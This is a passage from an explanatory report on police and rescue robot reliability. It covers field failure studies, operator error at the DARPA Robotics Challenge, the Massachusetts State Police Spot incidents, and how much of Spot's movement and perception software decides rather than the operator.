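In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of South Florida gathered records of how unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) failed outside the laboratory. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies of 15 models used in search and rescue or military work. One study covered the World Trade Center response, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests.

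The 13 robots came from three manufacturers. On average they ran for eight hours between failures, and they were available less than half the time. Engineers usually calculate availability like this:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

The robots averaged eight hours between failures and were available less than 50% of the time, so the average failure put a robot out of use for more than eight hours. A squad with a spare would still have no working robot on one call in four if each robot were out of use half the time, independently of the other.

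Across the wider set of studies, the average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure, according to Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of finishing a mission without one is e^(−t/M), where t is the length of the mission and M is the average time between failures:

| Average time between failures | 90-minute mission | 8-hour shift |
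|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 78% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 83% | 37% |
| 20 hours | 93% | 67% |

In *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) compared the same range with the needs of mine clearing and nuclear waste handling, where they thought robots' reliability must be guaranteed before use. These robots are more than 20 years old, so the figures shouldn't be used to estimate how often a newer robot such as Spot breaks down.

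The causes of failure are more useful today than the failure rates. In the two-year record, the platform caused 42% of the field robots' failures and the control system caused 29%. Carlson also found that manufacturers had designed and tested chassis and effectors for too narrow a range of conditions. Those weaknesses would have existed even in a robot that made no decisions.

Two other common problems were short wireless range in cities and too little bandwidth. These are especially serious for a remotely operated robot, which needs the link for every movement, whereas a robot following a stored route could continue for a while without it. Remote operation can therefore make a robot less reliable, even though it makes the robot's behaviour easier to predict.

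Carlson's thesis sorted 44 failures from 13 studies into physical and human ones, and divided the human ones into slips and mistakes. A slip is a wrong action by someone with the right plan, such as pressing "open gripper" instead of "close gripper". A mistake is a wrong plan carried out correctly, such as driving into a gap that is too narrow. Slips were more common, which suggests that training in judgement would have prevented only some of the human failures, because an operator who knows the right button can still press the wrong one. Spacing the buttons further apart, or requiring a second press before an irreversible action, deals with slips more directly.

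The 44 cases were representative examples rather than a full count, so they can't show what share of all failures people caused.

In two of the sources Carlson used, crews could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94% of the failures stopped the task until someone repaired the robot. A field repair causes only a small delay on a training ground, but a crew cannot safely reach a robot that fails in a room with a gunman.

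### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the finals of a disaster-response contest for robots in June 2015. Twenty-three teams entered, many with two-legged machines. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The operators worked at a distance, over a link that DARPA restricted to imitate poor communications at a disaster site.

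In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to explain their own failures. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues had competed as team WPI-CMU and had expected the robots to be the problem. Afterward they called operator error "the biggest enemy" of the robots' performance, although they also credited the operators with much of what went well.

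All six teams reported operator errors, but that count doesn't show how many errors each team made or how many failures had other causes. The reports were also voluntary. They may overstate the importance of human error, because a team can easily remember that somebody pressed the wrong key, while a software fault may take weeks to trace.

Atkeson and colleagues also looked for evidence that robots had fallen because they moved too fast, and found none. Working quickly had instead caused problems for the operators. Their own team deliberately worked slowly and finished its first run only about 30 seconds before the time limit. It was the only team to try every task over the two days without a fall or a reset. One team's success is weak evidence that working slowly helps, but a bomb squad with time to spare risks little by doing the same.

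Every robot combined manual control with automation. Typically, an operator marked a valve on the camera image, and software worked out how to move the arm. Software also kept the robots balanced. The finals therefore allow a comparison between teams that used more automation and teams that used less, but they can't show how a purely joystick-driven robot would have done.

In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) compared teams' attempts, times and critical incidents with how each team controlled its robot. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the work between operator and robot, and if their displays combined data from several sensors in one picture that the operator could view from different angles.

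A follow-up report by Boston Engineering (2022), the company that led the research, covers 20 teams and concludes that success did not depend on how much autonomy a team used. Neither handing more work to software nor keeping more for the operator reliably helped, even though DARPA had set up the event to favour autonomy.

The shape of the robot made a clearer difference. Some robots could stand on wheels, tracks or a wide base without having to balance:

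| | Stable robots | Robots that had to balance |
|---|---|---|
| Falls per attempt at moving around | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Falls per attempt at handling objects | 0% | 6.7% |
| Failed attempts at the door | 2.1% | 20.3% |

The researchers did not assign robots to teams, so some of this gap may reflect the skill of the teams that built stable machines. Two of the stable robots scored nothing. Still, the result supports a tracked robot for a flat corridor, where legs add a way to fail and bring little benefit.

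Neither study gives the share of failures that operators caused. One entry in the Boston Engineering report suggests why that share would be hard to calculate. An operator misses a step when switching the robot from one state to another, which causes a critical error. The report lists the error twice, once as an operator's shortfall and once as a badly made control tool. Both labels are reasonable, since better software would not have continued until the operator completed the step. A department that records such an event only as "operator error" may retrain the operator and leave the software unchanged.

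A human operator makes the whole system more reliable only if the operator rescues more missions than they spoil. In an invented example, a robot working alone would fail on 10% of missions, and an operator could save half of those. If the operator also spoiled 4% of the missions that would otherwise have succeeded, the total failure rate would be 8.8%, a small improvement. If the operator spoiled 8%, it would be 12.6%, which is worse than having no operator.

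### Software that catches errors

Some teams used software to catch trouble before the operator could. WPI-CMU's robot constantly estimated whether it was about to push itself over, as its designers explain in Atkeson, Babu and colleagues' *No Falls, No Resets*. In simplified form, the program calculated a warning point on the floor:

warning point = c + v × √(z ÷ g) + (F × z) ÷ (m × g)

Here c is the point on the floor below the robot's centre of mass, v is the sideways or backward speed of that centre, and z is its height. F is the outside force on the robot, m is the robot's mass and g is the strength of gravity. If the warning point leaves a safe area between the feet, the robot is likely to fall unless something changes.

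A 150-kilogram robot with its centre of mass one metre up might be pressing a drill against a wall. If the drill jams, it might push the robot backwards with a force of 100 newtons, and the robot's body starts to drift at 0.1 metres per second. The speed moves the warning point back by about 3 centimetres, and the force moves it back by another 7. If the safe area ends 8 centimetres behind the centre of mass, the software stops the arm immediately, even though the robot has hardly moved on camera.

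Something very similar happened on the second day of the finals. As the robot began to cut, its right forearm failed, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. The software cancelled the arm's movements and froze the robot in position while continuing to balance it, which gave the operator time to work out a recovery. The team credits this system with preventing two falls at the finals.

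Operators also caught errors. On the rough terrain, one of the robot's feet came down at an angle across two concrete blocks. The operators noticed quickly, stopped the robot and planned a way out. The software was better at detecting forces that didn't show on a screen, but the operators could work out a response to a situation it hadn't been programmed for.

IHMC, another team using the same model of robot, gave its operators an alarm that beeped when the robot's balance was off by about 2 centimetres and beeped faster as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the software stopped the arms. IHMC reported that operators no longer had to check every planned movement three times for collisions. They became less cautious, and the robot walked faster but fell less often.

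That result is encouraging, but mistakes in that setting had mild consequences because a crew could pick the robot up after a fall. An operator who relaxes in the same way beside a bomb may take risks that the alarm can't detect, such as pulling the wrong wire with the gripper, because the alarm only measures balance.

Operators across the teams wanted to keep some control themselves and to switch quickly between moving a single joint, choosing a target for the hand and selecting a whole task. When WPI-CMU's robot drove the vehicle, the operator could steer well despite delayed video but struggled to control speed through the robot's foot on the pedal. The team left the steering to the operator and had software hold the speed the operator chose. The driving then worked on both days.

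Atkeson and colleagues say that only operators who had trained for months could control the robots, and that even they made errors. They suggest that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

### Mistakes made before the robot moves

Some failures at the finals began long before anyone touched the controls. If a perfectly alert operator could not have avoided a failure with the robot as it was, the fault lies in the machine or in how people prepared it.

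WPI-CMU's team failed the drill task twice, and blamed one failure on an error in the design of its program and the other on a broken forearm. The broken forearm was a physical fault, but the team had planned to pick up and turn the drill with both hands, even though both forearms were rarely working at the same time. Atkeson and colleagues later called this plan "wishful thinking". MIT's team had also planned to use two hands, and had to skip the drill on the first day after a fall broke one of its robot's forearms.

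IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all tested their robots extensively on copies of the course, but all had software bugs that showed up only at the finals. One helped cause IHMC's robot to fall on the stairs. Small differences from the practice course also caused trouble. KAIST, the South Korean team that won, had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice. Another team's robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 centimetres.

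The teams knew the dimensions of nearly everything on the course in advance, an advantage a police squad will rarely have. The exception was the surprise task, which they learned the day before. It was pulling down a lever on one day and moving a plug from one socket to another on the other. The plug took about 11 minutes on average, twice as long as the lever. Critical incidents other than falls and resets affected 30% of attempts with the plug and 14% with the lever. A dropped plug hung near the robot's knees, and the researchers saw no team try to pick it up again. A loose object on a bomb call could present the same difficulty.

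Preparation errors can also stay hidden longer than operator errors. An operator who turns the wrong way will soon see the mistake on camera, but if a technician sets Spot's check-in limit to 18 hours instead of two seconds, the robot will drive normally until the link fails. Practice at the controls won't reveal the wrong setting, so a squad needs a written check before each mission and an occasional test in which someone deliberately disconnects the controller.

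Planning for a lost link was another weak point at the finals. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in an area where DARPA had promised a full connection. Atkeson and colleagues understood that another team's robot, CHIMP, crashed its vehicle after losing its link in the same way. The operator could not prevent the crash once the link was lost, but Atkeson and colleagues point out that CHIMP could easily have been programmed to stop the car by itself.

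### Spot's trial in Massachusetts

From August to November 2019, the Massachusetts State Police bomb squad borrowed a Spot robot, which was closer to a finished product than the experimental machines tested in the finals. The force was the first in the United States to use Spot, according to WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics’ Spot The Robot Dog* (2019). It used the robot in two real incidents as well as in tests.

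The squad already had experience with robots. In 2017 it owned 18 robotic platforms, most of them tracked, worth $1.8 million in total, and used them weekly. The police told WBUR that they had not added their own software to Spot, so custom software can't explain the faults that followed.

During a live bomb threat, officers switched Spot on and it went into "sit" mode. They could not get it to walk towards the target, a suspicious briefcase. OneZero's *The Creepy Robot Dog Botched a Test Run With a Bomb Squad* made public 28 pages of emails that describe the incident.

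During the loan, the robot also had what the emails call "front leg panic" and toppled over, and it paced in place on a steep slope, Gizmodo reported. Statt wrote in *Boston Dynamics’ Spot isn’t quite the terrifying robot hunter* that it also had trouble with tall grass and once fell "for no apparent reason".

If a robot sits when its operator wants it to walk, a technician may have to approach the briefcase instead. The robot does not pose the kind of danger that SWORDS did when it moved without a command. Spot may have stayed seated because of a fault or because the officers missed a step when starting it. It has to pass several checks before it will walk, and any check that protects against unwanted movement can also stop it from walking when the operator wants it to.

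The falls and the pacing are harder to reconcile with the idea that Spot is predictable. Human control determined where the robot was meant to go but couldn't guarantee that it would get there. An operator who pushes the stick forward expects the robot to go forward, but on the slope the balance and walking software responded in a way the operator had not asked for.

The police called the problems "initial hiccups", and Boston Dynamics said the squad had been using the robot in an early testing phase. Spot eventually filmed the briefcase, but the picture was poor. The force later bought two of the robots, which suggests its officers thought the faults were fixable or worth tolerating.

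In the Hyannis hostage case in March 2024, the suspect, who was carrying a rifle, knocked one of those robots over and headed for the stairs. Its operator, Trooper John Ragosa, used its self-righting function and walked it up the stairs behind him. The man knocked it over again and raised his rifle, and the robot lost communications. Troopers later found that he had shot it three times and disabled it, according to *Mass State Police robot dog “Roscoe” took bullets at Hyannis standoff*.

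The state police said the robot may have spared a police dog or an officer, according to CBS News' *Wounded Boston Dynamics robot may have saved "real dog" or officer*. Ragosa told Bloomberg, in *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025), that "it did its job". That is a fair judgement, even though the robot was broken by the end of the day. Its automatic self-righting function also made the remotely operated robot more reliable, since no operator could have balanced each leg by hand while an armed man walked away.

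### Missing failure rates

The public learned about the Massachusetts faults because outsiders asked for the records. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, asked the state police in August 2019 for files on their robots and received seven documents. It also asked for a policy on using robots but did not receive one. In April 2021, the journalist Todd Feathers asked the same force for its Spot manuals, policies and deployment reports (his request, *MSP Digidog reports*, is on the public-records site MuckRock).

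Emails like these can show what went wrong, but not how often. Five faults in 20 hours of use would be one every four hours, a worse rate than that of robots in the early 2000s, while five in 500 hours would be one every 100. To establish the rate, a department would have to publish the hours its robots ran as well as the faults. It would also need to record how each fault began, because a worn motor, a slip at the controls and a wrong setting made the day before all need different fixes.

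## Movement the robot decides for itself

The fourth premise of safety by command is that software decides little between the operator's command and the robot's action. Two American police forces' descriptions of their Spot robots help test this premise.

In January 2025, police in Portland, Oregon, introduced a Spot robot for the area's bomb squad. The Portland Police Bureau's press release, *Area Police Agencies Introduce Advanced 4-Legged Robot*, states that an officer operates it by remote control and that it is "not operated by artificial intelligence" but has limited collision avoidance. According to the release, Spot can climb stairs, pick up items, open doors and get past obstacles "with single commands".

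The City of Phoenix says its police robot, Spot, can right itself if it falls over or somebody pushes it, and can stop and move around objects in its path. It also has some preprogrammed abilities, such as opening different types of door handle, but a trained officer operates it.

Portland's statement is accurate if "operated" means deciding where the robot goes, but misleading if readers take it to include walking. A neural network has helped choose Spot's steps since version 4.0 of the software. Portland bought its robot in November 2024, so it very likely had that version or a later one.

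Phoenix tells the public more because it names movements that software carries out. But it doesn't explain who chooses which side of an object Spot passes on, or whether a fallen robot gets up by itself or only when an officer presses a button.

Sellers, by contrast, have a reason to stress autonomy. Police1's *How to buy tactical robots* (2020), a guide that the trade site has since updated, tells departments that "fully autonomous, AI-driven robots" have become essential tools. This is promotional copy about many kinds of robot, so it is poor evidence about Spot. But a police chief could easily read that description when buying a robot and then give the public the opposite one.

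### Where each foot lands

The thumbstick sets only direction and speed. Software chooses the pattern of steps, where and when to place each foot, and the angle of the body.

For years Spot selected its movements with model predictive control, in which software uses a model of the robot to predict the results of possible movements and picks the best. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that the robot compared dozens of these predictions, each with its own sequence of steps, in less than a millisecond, and a scoring system then selected one. This method worked well, but it used a lot of computing power, and a change that fixed one kind of fall could cause another.

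Version 4.0 added reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network improves by trial and error. The network practised in more than a million simulations with random stair sizes, floor friction and rough ground. It scored higher when it followed navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. The older controller still handles the tasks it does well, and the network makes the choices that engineers found hard to program.

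Boston Dynamics then tested the result on its own robots, which together run for more than 2,000 hours a week. When one falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in simulation and use it to train or test the network. The company had already put the average time between falls at hundreds of hours, and it reports that the new version falls less often. If the average were 300 hours and falls occurred at a constant rate, a robot would have a 0.5% chance of falling during a 90-minute mission. This estimate relies on the vendor's own figure, and most Spots work in industry, so the risk on rubble is probably higher.

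If Spot slips on a wet floor, it may recover by taking several steps too quickly for anyone to direct them with a thumbstick.

The operator steers the robot's body with the stick, and software decides where to put the feet. On most floors the exact foot positions don't matter, but they do if there is a tripwire. Even an operator who sees the wire on camera can't place each foot to step the robot over it. Developers can command foot positions to within 2 to 10 centimetres, but only to rearrange the feet of a robot that is staying where it is. The operator's best option is to pick a route that keeps the whole robot well clear of the wire.

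Software takes over more of the movement on stairs. When Spot detects a staircase, it adjusts its speed, tilts its body to match the slope and lines itself up with the centre, even under manual control. An officer who wants the robot to keep to one side so that colleagues can pass may find it moving back to the middle. Boston Dynamics advises operators not to interfere by stopping or quickly changing their commands, because stopping makes the robot less stable, which can make a fall more likely.

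### The maps behind each step

Spot chooses its steps with the help of small maps of its immediate surroundings. Each map is a grid, like a sheet of squared paper laid over the floor, with one value in every square. Boston Dynamics lists several kinds:

- A terrain map holds the estimated height of the ground.
- A validity map marks the squares where that estimate is unreliable.
- A "no step" map records whether the robot can put a foot there.
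- An obstacle map gives the distance to the edge of the nearest obstacle.

The distance in the obstacle map is positive outside an obstacle and negative inside it. A square half a metre from a wall would have the value 0.5, and a square 10 centimetres inside a large crate would have −0.1. The software treats anything more than 40 centimetres high as an obstacle because the robot can't step onto it. The robot's path could therefore cross a 30-centimetre platform but not a 45-centimetre one.

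Spot relies on a map of shapes, so it may mistake a low cart on wheels for a solid platform or miss a glass wall or a thin wire altogether. Boston Dynamics' *Hazard Avoidance* explains that other programs can correct these errors by sending Spot the position of a hazard.

The program also sets how strictly the robot must avoid the hazard. The "never step on" setting keeps the robot's feet off an area but lets it step over, while "never step across" keeps its whole body out. Both apply even when a person is driving. The milder "prefer to avoid" settings affect only autonomous navigation, so an operator with a joystick can still drive Spot through a puddle that it would avoid when following a recorded route.

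Since version 4.1 of its software, Boston Dynamics has offered hazard avoidance that uses foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. If such a model marks a cart as something never to step across, the robot will not walk over it, even if the operator commands it to. This may well prevent a fall, but it also means AI can block a movement that a person ordered.

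The company warns that this feature is not a safety system. A hazard also disappears from the robot's memory unless the detecting program keeps reporting it, ideally two to ten times a second. Police robots differ in software and equipment, so a department needs to check whether its robot has a hazard detector before telling the public that no AI is involved.

### Slowing and steering near obstacles

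By default, Spot tries to keep about 7.5 centimetres away from obstacles. Operators can add a cushion of up to 50 centimetres, according to Boston Dynamics' *How Spot Avoids Obstacles*. In the middle of an 80-centimetre doorway, the robot has 15 centimetres on each side. If an officer set a large cushion in a crowded lobby and forgot to reduce it, Spot might later not go through an open door.

Portland was right to call this protection limited, because Spot's depth cameras leave gaps at its corners. The front gaps close about two metres away, but the rear ones extend beyond the cameras' range. The robot keeps track of an obstacle that passes from view into a gap, but it may miss one that was in the gap all along. It may also fail to detect moving objects. An officer crouching near a back leg is therefore much harder for the software to avoid than a wall in front of the robot.

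Engineers have a simple formula for combining an operator's command with one that software calculates:

u = (1 − α) × u_operator + α × u_robot

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and α is the software's share, from 0 to 1. At 0 the operator has full control, and at 1 the operator's command has no effect. Suppose an operator drives straight ahead at 1 metre per second, while the software would slow to 0.6 metres per second and move left at 0.4 to avoid a chair:

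| Software's share (α) | Forward speed | Speed to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.25 | 0.9 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.75 | 0.7 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 1 | 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

Blending two safe commands can also produce an unsafe one. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the software steers right at the same rate, an equal blend cancels the two turns and sends the robot straight into the pillar. A system that blends commands therefore needs to check the combined command for collisions, or pick one side of the obstacle and keep to it.

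When the software's share of control, α, is large, the operator may be unable to override it. Suppose the stick allows at most 1 metre per second forward, and the software commands 0.5 metres per second backward. If α is 0.8, pushing the stick all the way forward contributes 0.2 metres per second forward and the software contributes 0.4 backward, so the robot moves backward at 0.2 metres per second. In this example, the operator can make the robot go forward only if α is less than two-thirds.

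Another common method leaves the direction to the operator and limits the speed. A robot that brakes at a rate of a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop from speed v. If the nearest obstacle is at distance d and the robot has to stop d_safe short of it, the speed has to satisfy:

v ≤ √(2a(d − d_safe))

With a = 1 metre per second squared, d = 0.5 metres and d_safe = 0.3 metres, the limit is 0.63 metres per second. If the operator commands 1 metre per second, the robot limits its speed to 0.63. At 0.8 metres from the obstacle, the robot would follow the same command unchanged, and at 0.3 metres it would stop.

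This calculation assumes that the robot starts braking instantly. If its sensors and software took 0.2 seconds to respond, the robot would travel further before braking, so the limit at half a metre would fall to about 0.46 metres per second. Spot's own software may use different rules, but any system that prevents collisions has to override some commands.

### When operators resist the help

Experiments with robot arms suggest that people value this kind of help but don't always like it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, studied an arm that predicted what its operator wanted to do and blended its own movement with the operator's. They concluded that the right amount of help depends on the robot's confidence in its prediction and on the individual user. A fixed level of help (α) would therefore work badly at some moments and for some people.

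In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2018), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues tested a robot arm that starts helping before the operator's goal is clear. If two cups stand side by side, for example, the arm can move towards both until it becomes clearer which one the operator wants. People finished faster and used the controls less than with a method that predicts a single goal before helping. Their opinions were still mixed, because some cared about keeping control as well as about speed.

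Using the controls less is a rough sign of a lower workload, but it doesn't show that the robot will collide with things less often. IHMC, one of the teams at the DARPA finals, reported fewer falls once software could stop its robot's arms. That is more direct evidence of safety, though not from a controlled comparison.

Operators are most likely to work against the software when its goal conflicts with theirs. A bomb technician might want to press Spot's body gently against a box to keep the box from sliding, while the avoidance software is set to keep the robot away from it. The technician can reduce the distance the robot keeps from obstacles, but has to know that the software is holding the robot back. Otherwise the robot seems sluggish, and the technician naturally pushes the stick harder. A message on the tablet such as "slowed for obstacle" would show the technician why.

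### Getting up, opening doors and picking things up

In ordinary remote operation, a fallen Spot gets up when the operator taps a self-right button, as Trooper Ragosa's did in Hyannis. The operator decides when the robot gets up, and software calculates how to roll the body and place the legs.

On a recorded route, Spot can get up after a fall without an operator's command. Whoever sets up the mission chooses the maximum number of attempts, and zero turns the feature off. Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation* warns that a robot that rights itself can damage itself, its equipment and its surroundings, and that without a limit on attempts it could destroy itself by repeatedly falling and getting up. Phoenix's phrase "self-righting technology" fits both this automatic feature and getting up on command, but only a command lets an officer first check that nobody is bending over the robot.

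Opening a door involves many more choices. In Boston Dynamics' *Arm Door Command*, an example program for developers, a person marks the handle and the hinge on a camera image. Spot then lines itself up, grabs the handle, opens the door and walks through. The tablet has a similar function, where the operator also enters the handle type and the direction the door swings.

An officer can easily overlook that the standard door command also takes the robot through the doorway. A tactical team may want to open the door and look inside before sending anything in. To keep the robot at the threshold, the officer has to stop it in time or open the door manually.

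Spot also can't detect a person behind a closed door. While it opens the door and walks through, it switches off the feature that detects moving objects, and there may not be enough room to avoid a collision. Boston Dynamics tells people to stay at least three metres away. Spot may fall if there are stairs close to either side of the door, because it can't handle stairs and a door at the same time.

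The software can't handle some doors because the gripper's depth sensor can't detect glass and may miss a black door or handle. The company suggests putting coloured tape or paper on dark surfaces, which is easy in a factory but not in a building with a gunman inside.

The arm can also move suddenly when it loses resistance. If somebody opens the door from the inside while Spot is pushing on it, the gripper may briefly move faster than the operator commanded. The operator started the push but couldn't have known that the door was about to open.

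To have the Spot robot pick something up, an operator touches the object on the screen and chooses how the gripper should hold it. Spot walks over and tries to grasp it, then the operator checks the camera and confirms whether the grasp worked. It helps to have a person make this check because a poor grip can make the robot and its arm move unpredictably.

Software can also be wrong about whether the gripper is holding anything. For example, a soft object may stay wrapped around the jaws after they open, while the software records the gripper as empty. By default, the reset command makes the arm release whatever it is holding before folding away. If a technician pressed reset to cancel a movement while Spot was carrying part of a bomb, the robot would try to release it.

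Portland's phrase "single commands" is accurate for all of this, but one tap may start a long series of movements. The officer has to know the whole series before giving the command.

### Walking to a point or along a route

When Spot walks to a set position instead of following the stick, its software controls the walk. If something blocks the way, the robot stops, but it may start moving again when the path clears. If a chair blocks Spot in a corridor, an officer who moves the chair might think the robot needs a new command, when the old one is still active. Cancelling the command before moving the chair would keep the robot from starting unexpectedly.

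Spot can repeat a route using Autowalk, a feature that runs from the operator's tablet. Autowalk uses Boston Dynamics' navigation system, GraphNav, which the company describes in its *Autonomy Technical Summary*. A person first has to drive the robot along the route. As it walks, the software creates waypoints, which are places the robot can return to, and edges, which connect one waypoint to the next.

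Each waypoint stores what the sensors detected there, such as the shapes of walls and any printed markers. Each edge stores the distance and direction to the next waypoint, along with any special instructions, such as how to take a staircase. To repeat the route, the robot matches what its sensors detect with the stored data to work out where it is relative to the nearest waypoint, then walks to the next one. It normally must stay inside a corridor around each edge.

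GraphNav has no single map with fixed coordinates for the whole building. If two corridors lead to the same storeroom, adding up the edges along one might place the storeroom 20 metres north of the entrance, while adding up the edges along the other might place it 20.4 metres north. This rarely affects navigation, because the robot only needs to find the next waypoint, but it could matter to a commander who wants to mark the robot's position on a floor plan.

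The robot can also get lost, especially in an empty room or one that has changed a lot since the recording. It then reports that it is lost and does not try to recover by itself, so somebody has to set its position again. If it still has its position but can't get past an obstacle, it reports that it is stuck.

A developer can tell GraphNav to follow a particular route, or give it only a destination waypoint and let the software pick the route. If that route is blocked, the software looks for another one on the map or tries places next to the recorded waypoints.

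When everything else fails, Spot can leave the recorded route and use its sensors to find a clear path to a nearby waypoint, even if no edge leads there. This feature is on by default. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Directed Exploration*, door A was open and door B was closed during the recording. If someone later closes A and opens B, the robot goes through B.

Detouring around a closed door is sensible in a factory, where a closed door usually isn't a warning. At a police scene, officers may have closed door A to keep people away from a hazard and opened door B to let residents out. A robot whose route went through door A could then detour through door B and walk into the people leaving. The operator can limit such detours by unchecking "Drive around large obstacles" on the tablet before the mission. Spot may still switch to a different route on its map, but it will no longer cross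 ground between unconnected waypoints.

When a robot explores without a map, its software chooses where to look next as well as how to get there. A person may set the area and purpose of the search, but nobody approves the route beforehand. Researchers have added their own navigation systems to Spot for this kind of exploration, in work inspired by the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves.

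### Learning from simulation

The network in Spot's standard software learned to follow an operator's commands more reliably, but researchers can replace the whole walking controller. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes a replacement that ran the robot at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times its normal top speed. The researchers used a licence that let them control individual joints. They adjusted a simulator until its data more closely matched data from the real robot, then trained the controller in it.

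The faster a robot moves, the less its operator can prevent. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.64 metres to stop from 1.6 metres per second, but almost 6.8 metres from 5.2 metres per second. Police robots with standard software don't run that fast. But two robots that look identical may behave very differently, so people who have learned to keep two metres from one Spot could be much too close to another.

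A learned controller is also harder to inspect than ordinary software, where an engineer can look for the rule that made the robot turn. A neural network stores its strategy in a huge set of numbers, so engineers rely on testing it in many situations and recording what the robot does. Boston Dynamics' thousands of hours of testing are good evidence that the walking works in general, but weaker evidence of why a particular robot stepped sideways in a stairwell.

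### Learning from operators

Engineers can use recordings of remote operation to train a robot to work without an operator. In the simplest method, imitation learning, a computer stores the camera images and the operator's commands at each moment. A neural network learns to predict the operator's next command from the images. Engineers can then send the network's commands to the motors in place of the operator's.

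The main difficulty is that small errors build up. Suppose a network makes 10 decisions a second during a 30-second task, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. An error may be harmless if the network recovers at once. But the recordings mostly show a skilled operator doing the task correctly, so the robot may not have learned how to get out of an awkward position. If it never recovered from an error, it would spend an average of 41 of its 300 decisions off course, compared with 0.3 if it always recovered at once.

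A robot that predicts a short series of movements at a time makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* to teach a two-armed robot tasks such as slotting in a battery. The robot learned from about 10 minutes of demonstrations and succeeded 80% to 90% of the time. That is a high success rate for so little practice, but a bomb squad could not accept one failure in every five to ten attempts.

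By August 2025, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute were using the same general method on Atlas, a humanoid robot. They trained a single network partly on recordings of people operating Atlas remotely. Using that network, Atlas walked, bent down and sorted parts of Spot, another robot, by itself. This is closer to hazardous-site work than a tabletop task is, because Atlas had to balance while using its hands. But it was working in a workshop, where engineers can repeat a task hundreds of times and pick up whatever the robot drops.

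Nuclear sites are more promising for this kind of training than bomb calls. Operators who empty similar waste containers every week produce many recordings of nearly the same task, and the site can build a harmless copy for practice. Bomb calls are too rare and varied to supply many examples, and New York's police could not use recordings of theirs because they keep no video or sensor data.

A department that keeps recordings of officers operating a robot should decide who may train software on them. A recording of an officer opening a door by joystick may help teach a later version to open doors by itself. The robot would look the same, but the description "an officer operates it" would become less accurate with each update.

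### A test for a particular movement

A movement can reasonably be treated as the operator's if the operator could have predicted and prevented it, even if software worked out the details. Otherwise, the software or the person who configured it made a choice that the operator could not. This test is more useful than labels such as "remotely operated" and "autonomous", which are too broad to settle who controlled a particular movement.

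| Movement | Could the operator predict it? | Could the operator prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spot puts a foot on a cable | Rarely | Yes, by choosing a route away from the cable |
| Spot takes rapid steps after a slip | No | No, there isn't time |
| Spot slows near a wall | Yes, with training | Yes, by changing a setting beforehand |
| Spot gets up after a button press | Yes | Yes, by not pressing it |
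| Spot walks through a door it has opened | Yes, with training | Yes, if the link works and the operator reacts in time |
| Spot starts again when someone moves a chair | Only if the operator knows the command is still active | Yes, by cancelling the command |
| Spot leaves its recorded route | Not in detail | Yes, by changing a setting beforehand |

These answers assume a trained operator who is watching and has time to respond. An operator who needs about a second to see a problem and respond can stop a robot walking slowly down a corridor, but not a leg that shoots out sideways. Preventing harm from fast movements therefore requires keeping people out of the robot's reach.

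A "no" means that the operator's judgement did not make the movement safe, so evidence of its safety has to come from testing the robot. The movement may still be a good one. The rapid steps Spot takes after a slip fail both parts of the test, but Spot would fall more often without them.

A weakness of the test is that an operator could learn to predict almost anything with enough training, which a manufacturer could use to blame the operator for a badly designed feature. To guard against this, investigators should ask what an ordinary trained operator would have expected from the information on the screen at the time. They would need a record of the robot's settings as well as the operator's commands, because several of the answers in the table depend on a setting that someone chose before the mission.

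By this test, the fourth premise is false for balance and footsteps, and only partly true for doors, obstacles and recorded routes. It is closest to true for the choice of destination during ordinary joystick driving. Portland could have told residents that an officer chooses where the robot goes and can stop it, while software chooses its steps and may slow it down or prevent it from moving. With this only slightly longer statement, the city would also have warned people nearby that the robot might not do exactly what the officer intends.

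## Software that selects what the operator sees

Software can also influence operators' commands through what it shows them. If a tablet draws a red box around a man's phone and labels it "gun", an officer may use the robot to pin him against a wall. The officer would have chosen every command and the robot would have obeyed, but the mistake would have begun with the label. The fourth premise of safety by command, that little remains for software to decide, therefore has to hold for sensing as well as for movement.

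### How much each function interprets

Live video involves the least interpretation, but software still limits how much detail reaches the screen. The Lemur 2, an indoor police drone, has a 4K camera and a 720p live feed, according to BRINC's product page *LEMUR 2*. A 4K picture has nine times as many pixels as a 720p one. Sending less makes sense because an uncompressed 4K picture is about 25 megabytes and would take 20 seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. The pilot can recover some of the detail by flying closer.

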